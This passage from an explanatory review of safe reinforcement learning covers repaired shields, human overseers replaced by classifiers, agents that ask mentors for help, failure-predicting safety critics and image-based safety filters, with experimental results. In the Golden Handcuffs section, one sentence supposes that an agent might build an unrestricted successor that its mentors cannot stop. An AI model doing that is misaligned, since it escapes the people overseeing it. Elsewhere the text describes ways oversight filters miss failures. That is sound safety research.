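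The system monitors the assumptions and pauses the agent when one fails. A learning program then weakens the failed assumption until it fits what has happened, and a second program checks whether a shield can still enforce all the rules. If it can't, the learning program weakens the rules as well. In the mine, the repaired rule requires pumping at high water only if there is no methane. The designer also wants the water to go down eventually, which requires the further assumption that methane-free periods of at least two steps keep recurring.

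Georgescu and colleagues trained agents in a mine where the original assumption held, then tested them in one where it did not. Success meant obeying the repaired rules:

| Controller | Success in the test | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller, original rules | 0% | −821 |
| Fixed controller, repaired rules | 100% | −1,018 |
| Learning agent, original shield | 0% | −747 |
| Learning agent, shield repaired at run time | 100% | −765 |

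A similar test used Seaquest, where oxygen began to drain twice as fast once it fell to a certain level. A shield computed for the normal rate failed in every episode. Run-time repair dropped some goals, such as reaching divers at depths that had become too dangerous, but kept the oxygen rule. With it, the submarine never ran out of oxygen and scored 59 points on average, compared with 76 for a shield that had the correct rate from the start. Two methods that limit average cost during training also kept the submarine supplied with oxygen, but scored only 20 to 22 points.

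A perfect score after a repair therefore means that the agent obeyed weaker rules than the designer wrote. In the mine, the repair weakened the rule against flooding to preserve the rule against explosions, which is probably what most people would want. But allowing the pump to run in the presence of methane whenever the water was high would also have resolved the logical conflict. The two rules contain no information about whether an explosion is worse than a flood, so the designer needs to specify which rules the repair may weaken.

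## Human overseers who decide what is catastrophic

A shield enforces only the rules its designer thought to write down. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) relies instead on a person who watches the agent and blocks every catastrophic action, which the paper defines as one the overseer finds unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. For example, a learner may drive a car too slowly but may never hit a pedestrian.

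The overseer only has to recognise an accident that is about to happen, not list possible accidents in advance. But someone has to watch every step, and training can take a hundred million steps. Saunders and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to take over from the human overseer.

### From a person to a classifier

At each step, the agent proposes an action. If the person considers it catastrophic, they send a safe action to the environment instead, and the agent receives a penalty. The system records each state, the proposed action and the person's decision. After about 4.5 hours, a neural network learns from these records to imitate the decisions. The network then replaces the person permanently, and the game, which had been slowed down for them, returns to full speed.

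The network scores each proposed action, and the system blocks any action whose score exceeds a threshold. A low threshold misses few catastrophes but blocks many harmless actions, which can stop the agent from learning its task. Saunders and colleagues suggest starting very low and raising the threshold until the agent can learn. This procedure favours safety, but some catastrophes may still score too low to be blocked.

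They tested the scheme on three Atari games. Since nothing in an Atari game is a real catastrophe, they chose one outcome in each game to count as one:

| Game | Stipulated catastrophe | What happens after a block | Catastrophes under the scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle comes close to the bottom of the screen | The paddle moves up | None |
| Space Invaders | The player shoots their own defensive barriers | The same move without firing | None |
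| Road Runner | The player loses a life on Level 1 | The agent chooses again | 0.0001 deaths per frame |

Agents without oversight had more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. In Road Runner, they died 5,000 times per million frames. The scheme reduced deaths by a factor of 50, which still left 100 per million frames. The classifier was unreliable in this game, where the catastrophes were more varied.

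Saunders and colleagues also applied the same Pong classifier to other agents, including one they had trained to seek out the forbidden zone, and it blocked every catastrophe. Human overseers therefore don't have to repeat their work for every new agent.

These experiments test the imitation of human overseers better than they test human judgement. Saunders and Sastry oversaw the agents themselves and had decided beforehand what counted as a catastrophe. In Pong, a simple rule about the paddle's position would have identified the same catastrophes. The case for a human overseer is strongest where nobody can write such a rule, and none of the three games tests that situation.

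### Penalties without blocking

Saunders and colleagues also trained agents that received the penalty but were no longer blocked after the period of human oversight. These agents had far fewer catastrophes than agents trained without any oversight, but never stopped having them. In Space Invaders, the learning algorithm limited every reward to +1 or −1, so the penalty could not outweigh the points an agent might earn. This does not explain the continued catastrophes in Pong, where the penalty exceeded the agents' best total score by 46.

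Two other explanations were possible. The agent chose its actions at random, with probabilities set by its network, so it might occasionally pick a bad one by chance. Or it might have forgotten what it had learned about the forbidden zone, as Lipton and colleagues had described. To test these explanations, Saunders and colleagues counted how often a Pong agent attempted a catastrophic action while the classifier was blocking it, then switched off the random choice, the learning, or both.

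| Attempted catastrophes per episode | Network still learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of action | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most likely action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the random choice did not help while the network was still learning, but switching off the learning did, so forgetting is the likelier cause. After the agent had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action still drifted between one in a billion and three in ten. The results with learning switched off depend on when the experimenters froze the network, because a network frozen when that probability was three in ten would have done much worse.

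Forgetting can thus make a penalty fail even when the penalty is large enough by the calculations of Thomas and colleagues or Massiani and colleagues. The blocked agent also forgot, but it could relearn from attempts that the classifier stopped, so the classifier has to stay in place for as long as the agent keeps learning.

### Catastrophes that a person can see coming

Saunders and colleagues chose only "locally avoidable" catastrophes, which the agent can avoid by changing course just before they happen. In Pong, for example, the paddle can move up at the last moment before it enters the forbidden zone. Losing a point is not locally avoidable, because it is often too late to reach the ball by the time it is about to pass the paddle. The decisive mistake may have come hundreds of frames earlier.

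An overseer can recognise an imminent failure without being good at the game, but they would have to understand the game well enough to predict a mistake's consequences to block it hundreds of frames before they occur. A locally avoidable catastrophe has almost no unsafe set around it, so a person who knows only the failure set can prevent it. The crash of the car heading for a wall at 20 m/s is not locally avoidable, because the car has to start braking about 41 m away.

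The overseer's reaction time adds to this distance. If they take one second to react, the car covers another 20 m, so they have to notice the danger at 61 m. Saunders and colleagues could slow their games down, but they acknowledge that their scheme cannot be used for inherently fast tasks.

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) studies an expert who presses an emergency stop when something bad happens. Its theory assigns the expert a probability of stopping each action in each state. This doesn't cover delayed reactions, because the timing of a delayed stop depends on what happened earlier. The experiments therefore include delays separately.

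### What the overseer's time costs

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time $C$ with a simple formula:

$$C=t_{\text{human}}\times\rho\times N_{\text{cat}}.$$

Here $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person needs to judge one observation, $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophic examples the classifier needs, and $\rho$ is the number of observations the person has to watch for each such example. In Pong, a judgement took 0.8 seconds, the classifier needed 120 examples, and one observation in 166 was catastrophic:

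$$0.8\text{ s}\times166\times120\approx 4.4\text{ hours}.$$

The value of $\rho$ was low only because the untrained agent kept heading for the forbidden zone. Once it had learned to stay away, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. With an agent that was this careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would take

$$0.8\text{ s}\times100{,}000\times120\approx 111\text{ days}$$

without a break, or 333 eight-hour working days. The safer the agent already is, the more it costs to train a classifier to protect it.

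A catastrophe that the agent can reach only late in a game has the same effect. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores many rooms, an agent might need 100 million frames to find all the ledges it could fall from. Saunders and colleagues estimate that overseeing it would take a year or more of human time. At the Pong overseers' pace, judging every frame would take about two and a half years of nonstop work.

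Penalties can also stop the agent from producing the examples that the classifier needs. In Space Invaders, the player has three barriers and starts on the left. After the person had blocked a few shots at the left barrier, the agent stayed to the left of it and away from the other two. Saunders and colleagues estimate that waiting for the agent to shoot at the other two barriers would have taken 70 hours. They instead started some episodes in the centre or on the right, which is easy in a simulator.

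The formula covers the examples needed to train the classifier, but proving that the classifier is reliable would take more examples. If the classifier caught all 120 catastrophes in a separate test, its true miss rate could still be as high as 2.5% at 95% confidence.

### Judging imagined accidents

A person can also judge accidents that have not happened. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, asked 20 contractors to explore a simulated arena for eight hours each without falling off its edge. A neural network trained on recordings of this exploration learned to generate video of what would follow any sequence of actions. Contractors then spent ten hours watching generated clips and drawing a curve for each one. The curve rose as the agent approached an apple and went negative near the edge. A second network learned to predict these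 curves, and the agent used both networks to plan its route to the apples.

After the first round of feedback, the system searched for clips that the second network rated especially high or low, and the contractors judged those too. Since the system can generate such clips on purpose, people don't have to wait for a careful agent to make a mistake. The process still took 170 hours of human work for one simple task.

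In the arena with the cliff edge, this led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls than training a standard agent. Most of the remaining falls happened to the contractors while they were exploring. Removing recordings of those falls from the training data did not significantly change the finished agent's safety, so the agent did not need examples of real accidents. It ate two of the three apples on average. The standard agent lost one point for each fall, and penalties of 5 and 10 points kept it from learning the task.

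Rahtz and colleagues assume only that a person can recognise when a sequence of events contains an unsafe state or is heading towards one. This is easy when the agent is at the edge of a cliff, but it would be much harder if the decisive mistake came long before the accident, as in Pong.

### Asking for help

Another way to save the overseer's time is to let them leave and have the agent call them back. Saunders and colleagues point out that an algorithm that decides when to call must never miss a new kind of catastrophe. The agent in *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) learns to detect and avoid irreversible states, such as when a robot arm has pushed an object off a table, and asks for help only when it needs it. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), a robot exploring difficult terrain learns to predict when a remote operator's guidance would be useful,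 because badly timed interventions add to the operator's workload without improving the robot's performance.

Neither approach comes with a proof that the agent will ask in time. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, examine when such a proof is possible. At each step, their agent either acts on its own or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do in that situation. Let $\mu_t(s,a)$ be the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ avoids catastrophe at step $t$, if none has happened before. The chance of getting through all $T$ steps is then

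$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(s_t,a_t).$$

The agent never observes these probabilities. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend and survives doesn't find out how likely a crash was.

Standard learning theory requires only that the average loss per step approach zero, which, like a positive cost budget, allows some fatal mistakes. Plaut and colleagues instead require the agent's total extra risk, compared with the mentor's, to approach zero as $T$ grows, and they also want the agent to ask for help less and less often.

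In general, an agent cannot both avoid catastrophe and seldom ask its mentor for help. Suppose each situation is a number between 0 and 1, and that range consists of many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and the agent cannot use what it learns in one section to work out which action is safe in another. An agent that seldom asks has to guess in most sections and is wrong about half the time. With a million steps, 1,000 questions and the number of sections used in the proof, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 2%, even though the mentor is never at risk.

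The result changes if the mentor follows a rule from a known class that is simple enough to learn by ordinary methods. For this case, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose total extra risk and rate of questions both approach zero. It combines two parts:

1. A standard learning algorithm predicts what the mentor would do. It asks at random times to check its predictions, so it makes few mistakes.
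2. Before following a prediction, the agent looks for a similar situation in which the mentor chose the same action. If there is none, it asks. Any mistake it still makes is therefore a small one.

### Reward without resets

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends this result to agents that also have to earn reward. The environment can have infinitely many states, actions can be irreversible, and nobody resets the environment. The main theorem is that the agent's average reward per step can approach the mentor's while the rate at which it asks for help approaches zero.

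Without a mentor, no algorithm could guarantee this. In their "Heaven or Hell" example, one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent that has tried neither cannot tell which is which.

The number of questions grows roughly as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $T$ is the number of steps and $n$ is the number of variables that describe a state. If we ignore the theorem's other factors, an agent with a million steps asks a question at 3% of them when there is one variable, at 53% when there are ten and at 93% when there are a hundred. The agent eventually becomes independent, but with a realistic number of variables this could take far longer than any practical run. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest that starting with recorded data could greatly reduce the number of questions.

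### What the mentor must know

In these papers, the mentor only demonstrates actions, and nobody has to say what is catastrophic, even case by case. The agent's behaviour doesn't depend on the probabilities $\mu_t$, so the same run satisfies the guarantee for every definition of catastrophe that meets the theorem's assumptions.

In return, the mentor needs more skill than the Atari overseers, who only had to spot an imminent failure. The mentor must be available whenever the agent asks, and the environment has to pause until they answer. They don't have to be perfect, but the agent's safety is measured against theirs, so a reckless mentor can produce a reckless agent. The 2024 paper also requires the mentor to have some minimum chance of avoiding catastrophe at every step. It argues that a mentor for high-stakes work should be almost always safe, and that if no such person exists, it may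 be better not to use AI for that work.

The other main assumption is that what the mentor does in one state is nearly as safe in a similar state:

$$\big|\mu_t(s,\pi^m(s))-\mu_t(s,\pi^m(s'))\big|\le L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert.$$

Here $\pi^m(s)$ is the mentor's action in state $s$, and $L$ limits how fast the risk can change with distance. For example, if a doctor can safely ignore a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, they can probably safely ignore a 3.1 mm spot in the same place too.

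Whether this assumption holds depends partly on the mentor. Suppose a driving instructor keeps coasting towards the wall until the last moment at which braking still works. Coasting is safe just before that point and fatal just after it, so no value of $L$ is large enough. If the instructor instead always brakes from 60 m, the nearest state in which they coast is about 18 m from any state in which coasting is fatal. The assumption can therefore hold for a cautious mentor but fail for a more daring one, even if neither ever crashes.

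The agent also has to measure similarity correctly. If the risk from a spot jumps at exactly 3 mm, the measure must place 3 mm and 3.1 mm far apart. The agent doesn't need to know $L$, but it must recognise unfamiliar states without error, which Plaut and colleagues describe as a major open problem.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* replaces distance with a different measure of novelty. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent treats a reward of $-L$ as possible (this $L$ is unrelated to the one above). After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from trying anything new and a lot to lose. It hands control to a mentor whenever its expected value falls below a fixed level. If $L$ is large enough, only a mentor can be the first to cause an event that a short computer program can recognise. Each extra bit in that program doubles the $L$ required, so protection against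 catastrophes that are complicated to describe requires an extremely cautious agent.

The agent is theoretical, and no computer could run it exactly. Its aversion to novelty can keep it from achieving things its mentors cannot. It might also build a successor without the same restrictions, and a mentor who took over the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

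## Learning danger from recorded failures

Human overseers and mentors have to be available while the agent learns, but a sensor can often detect that a robot has fallen or hit something. Two methods need only this kind of signal. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) trains a failure predictor on recorded accidents and switches to a second policy when the predicted risk is high. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar et al., 2020) uses failures from the agent's own exploration and trains the predictor to overestimate the risk of failure.

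### Estimating the chance of failure

Both methods use a safety critic that estimates a probability of failure, whereas the critics trained on the safety Bellman equation estimate a worst-case margin. Recovery RL takes its critic from Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*. Let $c(s)$ be 1 if $s$ is in the failure set and 0 otherwise. The critic then satisfies

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a)=c(s)+\big(1-c(s)\big)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb E\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s',a')\big],$$

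where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action that the current policy takes there. Every episode ends at its first failure. If $\gamma_{\text{risk}}=1$, the critic therefore gives the probability that the agent will ever fail. With a lower discount factor, a certain failure $k$ steps ahead counts as only $\gamma_{\text{risk}}^k$.

The alarm sounds when $Q_{\text{risk}}$ exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon_{\text{risk}}$. Suppose a car drives towards a wall at a constant 20 m/s, covering 2 m per step. It needs 40 m to stop.

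| $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ | $\varepsilon_{\text{risk}}$ | Alarm sounds at | In time to brake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 10 m (5 steps) | No |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 26 m (13 steps) | No |
| 0.95 | 0.3 | 46 m (23 steps) | Yes |
| 0.99 | 0.3 | 238 m (119 steps) | Yes, but far too early |

The right setting also depends on how the car drives, because the critic predicts failure under the current policy. Suppose the car is 41 m from the wall and will brake as hard as it can from the next step on. Coasting for one more step makes a crash unavoidable, but because the car then brakes, the crash happens 35 steps later. At $\gamma_{\text{risk}}=0.95$, the critic's estimate is only 0.17, so the alarm doesn't go off.

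Thananjeyan and colleagues chose discount factors between 0.5 and 0.85. With an exact critic, these settings would give 2 to 8 steps' warning of an inevitable failure, similar to the fear radius of 5 in intrinsic fear. They found that too high a discount factor spread high risk estimates over so many states that the critic could hardly tell safe states from unsafe ones.

A threshold of 0.3 therefore doesn't mean the agent accepts a 30% risk. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the gap between a discounted limit and a limit on the true failure probability disappears as the discount factor approaches 1. With a lower discount factor, the designer can restore the guarantee by tightening the limit. For a run of 100 steps, this reduces the risk allowance per step by 42% at a discount factor of 0.99, and to practically zero at 0.8.

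### Recovery RL

Recovery RL separates doing the task from staying safe:

1. The designer records a set of transitions that includes failures. The recordings don't have to show the task.
2. The safety critic and a recovery policy train on these recordings. The recovery policy learns to choose actions with a low $Q_{\text{risk}}$.
3. The agent starts learning its task. At each step, a task policy, which is trained only on the task reward, proposes an action $a_{\text{task}}$. The agent carries it out if $Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a_{\text{task}})\le\varepsilon_{\text{risk}}$, and otherwise takes the recovery policy's action.
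4. The critic and both policies continue to learn from the results.

The recovery policy only has to reach a nearby state with low risk, while the reset policy in Leave No Trace has to return to the start. When the recovery policy takes over, the algorithm records the outcome as if the task policy's proposed action had caused it, so the task policy can learn that proposing a dangerous action leads to a detour. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed its task. The filter has to stay in place after training, as does a shield that attributes outcomes to the actions it rejected.

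Thananjeyan and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tasks. In four of them, the agent steered past obstacles or through a maze, in one case using only camera images. In the other two, a robot gripper had to lift a red block without toppling the blocks around it. One version added a second arm that moved back and forth through the workspace.

Each algorithm's score was its number of successes plus one, divided by its number of failures plus one. In the final version of the paper, published in *IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters* in 2021, Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method in simulation, and 3 times higher on a physical robot. When failures are rare, the score is very sensitive to small changes in their number. An agent with 100 successes scores about 10 if it has 9 failures and 101 if it has none.

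The comparison is also reasonably fair because every competing method with a safety critic received the same recordings. The results therefore support using the critic to switch policies rather than adding its estimate to the training objective. How the recovery policy works also matters. On the block tasks, a version that planned with a learned dynamics model clearly beat the earlier methods, but a version without a model did much worse.

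The physical test used a da Vinci surgical research robot, which had to move its instrument to within 2 mm of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles. The algorithms received only images from an overhead camera. A separate neural network detected collisions from the robot's joint positions and other readings, so the failure signal was partly learned. Each algorithm had three runs, and Recovery RL was generally safer and more successful than its two competitors.

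Thananjeyan and colleagues also checked whether the recovery policy was already in control when a failure occurred. If it was, the critic had detected the danger, though perhaps too late. The table gives results with and without a learned dynamics model.

| Task | Recorded transitions | Of these, with a failure | Failures with recovery active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 | 83% / 86% |
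| Maze, from images | 20,000 | 3,466 | 72% / 58% |
| Lifting a block | 20,000 | 363 | 95% / 98% |
| Lifting a block, moving arm | 20,000 | 896 | 55% / 27% |
| Surgical robot | 6,000 | 649 | 0% / not tested |

When a failure occurred in most of the simulated tasks, the critic had usually given a warning, but the recovery policy could not prevent the failure. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that the system could call a human supervisor in such cases. That would not have helped on the surgical robot, because the critic did not detect the danger before any of the failures.

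Training on recorded failures mattered more than later updates. On the basic block task, performance fell sharply without this training, but much less when the critic and recovery policy stopped learning after it. Just 1,000 of the 20,000 transitions were enough for good results. If failures were as common in this smaller set as in the full one, it contained only about 18.

### Making the critic pessimistic

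Bharadhwaj and colleagues don't require a set of recorded failures. Their agent starts with little or no data, and most of its experience ends without a failure, so its critic tends to underestimate the risk of actions it has never seen.

Filtering actions makes this worse. Suppose ten untried actions each carry a 10% risk, and the critic's estimates range from 2% to 18%. A filter with a 5% threshold lets through only actions whose risk the critic has underestimated by at least half.

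Bharadhwaj and colleagues counter this by adding a term to the critic's training loss:

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb E_{a\sim\text{data}}\big[Q_C(s,a)\big]-\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q_C(s,a)\big]\Big)+\text{ordinary prediction error}.$$

Here $Q_C$ is the estimated risk and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. Minimising the loss raises the estimates for actions that the current policy $\pi$ would choose and lowers them for actions in the recorded data. The two effects cancel if the policy behaves as it did in the data, so the correction mainly affects new behaviour.

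The agent draws an action from its policy and accepts it if the estimated risk is at most $\varepsilon$. Otherwise it tries again, up to 100 times, and if every action fails the test it takes the one with the lowest estimate. The threshold adjusts to recent experience:

$$\varepsilon=(1-\gamma)(\chi-\hat V_C),$$

where $\chi$ is the allowed probability of failure per episode and $\hat V_C$ is the recent failure rate. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\chi=5\%$ and a recent failure rate of 2%, the threshold is 0.0003. If the recent rate rises to 6%, the threshold becomes negative. No estimated probability can then pass, so the agent always takes the least risky action it has drawn.

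### The bound on failures during training

Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that after each update of the policy, with high probability,

$$\Pr(\text{failure})\ \le\ \chi+\zeta+B-\frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma},\qquad B=\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_C\sqrt{2\delta}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The term $\zeta$ is the error in measuring the recent failure rate, and $\Delta$ is the amount by which the critic overestimates the added risk of the new policy's actions. The term $B$ covers the danger of changing the policy. It grows with $\delta$, the limit on how much one update may change the policy, and with $\epsilon_C$, the largest average change in risk in any state.

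At the settings used in the experiments, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.01$, $B$ is about $1{,}400\,\epsilon_C$. If an update changes the risk by 0.001 in the worst state, $B$ is 1.4, which is above the maximum possible probability of 1. The critic would have to overestimate the added risk by at least 0.014 to cancel $B$.

Since $\epsilon_C$ is unknown before the update, Bharadhwaj and colleagues propose assuming its largest possible value, 2. The overestimate then has to exceed 28, which is impossible because they cap the critic's output at 1. The theorem explains why pessimism and small updates help, but it does not guarantee a low failure rate at these settings.

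They also show that if the designer gradually lowers $\chi$, the total number of failures grows no faster than the square root of the amount of experience. A hundred times as much experience would therefore lead to at most about ten times as many failures.

### Failure rates in five simulations

The experiments covered two navigation tasks with traps, two tasks in which a robot arm pushed a block, and one in which a four-legged robot had to walk without falling. They mainly compared the pessimistic critic with an ordinary algorithm, the same algorithm with a penalty of 10 for each failure, a method that limits average cost, and an adaptation of Leave No Trace with 20 critics. The pessimistic critic reduced the failure rate by up to 50% compared with earlier methods, with similar or higher rewards. The cost-limiting method and the Leave No Trace adaptation also brought failures close to zero,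 but later in training.

The average failure rate fell below the designer's limit after about 500 episodes of 500 steps each. Even with a limit of zero, there were "quite a few failures", which Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute mainly to the critic's errors early in training. On the walking task, every algorithm started with a controller that could already keep the robot standing.

It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from pessimism, because results were nearly the same whether the strength of the correction, $\alpha$, was 0.05, 0.5 or 5. In most of the experiments, the designer's limit was 3%, which allows 30 failures per 1,000 episodes. That many would be unacceptable if each one destroyed a robot.

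### Simulated and staged failures

Both methods need examples of failure before they can predict it. Srinivasan and colleagues let the agent fail in a safer practice environment, such as a simulator, then use the same critic to filter its actions on a new task. They also suggest practising with a slow-moving robot or using records of past car accidents.

Practice data can also make the critic too pessimistic. If the agent behaved recklessly early on, the critic may rate a careful action as dangerous because of what the agent did next. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train the critic on episodes in which it already filters the agent's actions. Bharadhwaj and colleagues address the opposite problem, excessive optimism, by making the critic more pessimistic. Doing this to a critic trained on reckless behaviour could make the agent needlessly cautious.

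A simulator may also differ from the real world. Chen and colleagues' failure predictor, for example, missed far more doomed states on the real humanoid than in simulation. Ju and colleagues try to prepare their critic for such differences by varying the simulated robot's physical properties and disturbing its movements.

Another response is to adjust the filter after training. The filter in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) becomes more cautious when its predictions of the next safety value prove too optimistic. In the long run, the share of steps with such errors cannot exceed a level $\alpha$ chosen by the designer. An $\alpha$ of 1% allows about 100 errors in 10,000 steps, and they could all occur on the approach to the same wall. The guarantee also applies to the learned safety value, which may be wrong.

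Thananjeyan and colleagues instead staged failures. For the navigation tasks and the surgical robot, they placed the agent at random positions and steered it towards the nearest obstacle. For the block tasks, they guided the gripper to the red block and added random movements once it was close. This is reasonable when the worst outcome is a bump against a piece of plastic, but not when it is a collision with a pedestrian. Staged failures also cover only the kinds of accident the designer has thought of.

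### Imagined failures

A learned model of the dynamics allows the agent to practise failing without real accidents, as SMBPO did with its simulated crashes. The model may be wrong in unfamiliar situations, however, and a filter trained on its mistakes could be unsafe. Dyna-SAuR, the algorithm that Eisele and colleagues introduced in April 2026, addresses this by treating uncertainty as a form of failure:

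1. An ensemble of seven neural networks learns the dynamics from an initial set of recordings. Where the networks disagree, the algorithm considers the model uncertain.
2. A safety filter trains entirely inside the model. It earns 1 for each step that avoids both failure and uncertainty, and loses 100 if it enters either. A small extra penalty discourages it from blocking more actions than necessary.
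3. The agent learns its task in the model and the real environment, with the filter replacing any blocked action with the closest allowed one.
4. The new data make the model reliable in more situations. The process then repeats with a less restrictive filter.

Eisele and colleagues tested this on two simulated tasks. In one, a cart had to carry a balanced pole to a goal near the end of its track. In the other, a two-legged walker had to move forward without leaning too far or letting its height leave a fixed range. The height limit requires foresight, because once the walker has jumped too high, it cannot avoid failure in the air.

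The cart failed at most once in each of ten runs. On both tasks, Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures than any of the three comparison methods. It earned the highest reward of the safety methods on the cart task and about the same as the best of them on the walker. A similar model-based algorithm without a filter earned more on both tasks but failed far more often.

These counts exclude the initial recordings, which took 30,000 steps for the cart and 4 million for the walker. Each later round of training added only 40,000 steps. A stabilising controller collected the recordings without safety constraints, with random noise added to its actions and every second action chosen at random. The comparison is fair because the competing methods received the same number of uncounted practice steps. However, a real walking robot would probably fall many times during this initial phase. Existing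 records could replace the phase if they covered enough different actions.

Using imagined failures also requires the designer to supply more than a sensor signal. Like SMBPO, the algorithm needs a rule that recognises failure in any predicted state, such as a maximum angle for the pole. It also needs an estimate of how long the machine can keep running once failure is unavoidable, because the filter trains from states shortly before an imagined failure. Eisele and colleagues chose 10 to 50 steps before failure for the cart and 20 to 100 for the walker. When they removed these starting states from the cart task, the number of failures rose.

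## Failure regions marked by images and sentences

A maximum pole angle is easy to write as a rule, but many failures are hard to define that way. Suppose a robot arm has to pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling any. A rule for spills would need the position of every sweet, and predicting a spill would take a model of how the bag deforms. But a person can tell from a photograph of the table whether any sweets are lying on it.

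*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) uses labelled photographs instead of a rule to define failure. Its latent safety filter learns from the labels what a failure looks like, then computes which earlier states make failure unavoidable.

### From camera images to an unsafe set

The filter has three learned parts:

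1. A world model learns from recordings of the robot's camera images and actions. It compresses each image into a latent state, a list of numbers that summarises the scene, and predicts how an action will change it.
2. A classifier learns from the labelled images to give safe latent states a positive number and failures a negative one. This number is the margin function.
3. A safety critic and a recovery policy learn from the safety Bellman equation, using only transitions that the world model predicts.

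The recovery policy takes over whenever a proposed action would lead to a state whose safety value is too low. The critic learns without causing further real spills, but the recordings must already contain some.

The classifier minimises

$$\frac{1}{N_{\text{safe}}}\sum_{\text{safe}}\max\big(0,\ \delta-g(z)\big)+\frac{1}{N_{\text{fail}}}\sum_{\text{failed}}\max\big(0,\ \delta+g(z)\big),$$

where $g(z)$ is the margin of latent state $z$ and $\delta$ is a small positive number. The loss is zero once every safe image scores at least $\delta$ and every failure at most $-\delta$. Because the two groups have separate averages, a few hundred images of spills count as much as thousands of safe ones.

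The quadrotor's margin shrank steadily as it fell, but a classifier's margin doesn't measure distance to failure, so it may be the same for a bag lying flat and one about to spill. Combined with discounting, this can delay the alarm. Suppose every safe state has a margin of 1 and every failure a margin of −1. A state that leads unavoidably to a spill in $k$ steps then has a discounted value of $1-2\gamma^k$. At $\gamma=0.95$, this is positive if the spill is more than 13 steps away, so the critic would classify the state as safe. On their real robot, Nakamura and colleagues intervened at a value of 0.3 instead of zero. In this example, that threshold would extend the warning to 20 steps, or 1.3 seconds at the robot's 15 steps per second.

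### A car, two red blocks and a bag of Skittles

The first test used a simulated car that drove at a constant speed and had to steer around a circle. The car had only three state variables, so a grid calculation could provide the exact unsafe set for comparison. One filter learned from camera images and the car's heading, and another learned from the true state.

| Filter | Unsafe but labelled safe (share of all states) | Safe but labelled unsafe (share of all states) | Safe starts from which it avoided the circle |
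|---|---|---|---|
| True state | 1.1% | 0.8% | 246 of 250 |
| Images | 0.3% | 2.1% | 240 of 250 |

The image-based filter was nearly as good, and it erred mostly by being too cautious. However, the simulator supplied the failure labels, so the experiment did not test human labelling.

In the second test, a simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch, push and tilt the red blocks as long as neither fell over, so a rule against contact would have been too strict. In one recorded failure, the critic flagged the danger at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, while the classifier flagged only the final image, at step 28, when they had fallen.

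Nakamura and colleagues compared their filter with the failure-probability critic of Srinivasan and colleagues, using the same world model and classifier for both. Each controller made 50 attempts.

| Controller | Lifted the block safely | Knocked over a red block | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task policy alone | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| With probability critic, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
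| With probability critic, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| With latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The latent filter prevented nearly half the failures and left no attempts unfinished. The probability critic was very sensitive to its threshold, but the comparison covered only two settings, so a better one may exist.

The third test used a real robot arm and an open bag of Skittles. The training data contained 1,000 recordings of random movements, 150 of safe lifts and 150 of spills, and the researchers labelled the images by hand. They then gave the arm a deliberately poor task policy, trained on demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag by its closed end, with the opening sealed so that nothing could fall out.

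Without the filter, this policy spilled Skittles in 11 of 15 runs, often losing about 85% of the bag. With the filter, it spilled in 4 runs, losing a single Skittle in three of them and 24% of the bag in the fourth. The filter did not hinder a well-trained policy, which lost at most one Skittle in 15 runs with or without it.

The filter also worked with green and purple Skittles bags and with a black cloth on the table, none of which were in its training data. It failed to prevent spills from bags of classic and peanut M&Ms, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the image encoder recognised the new bags as similar, but the world model could not predict how they would move. A filter can therefore fail even with correct labels if the predicted dynamics are wrong.

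### When the world model predicts safety without evidence

Gaps in the recordings can make the filter classify safe states as unsafe or unsafe states as safe. After Nakamura and colleagues removed right turns from the car's training data, the filter classified states as unsafe when a right turn was the only way to avoid failure.

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, show the more dangerous case. Their simulated car had to avoid two regions, but the recordings never showed it entering one of them. When the world model predicted what would happen if the car drove into that region, the car in the prediction jumped to a safe place elsewhere. A critic trained on such predictions learns to treat driving into the region as harmless.

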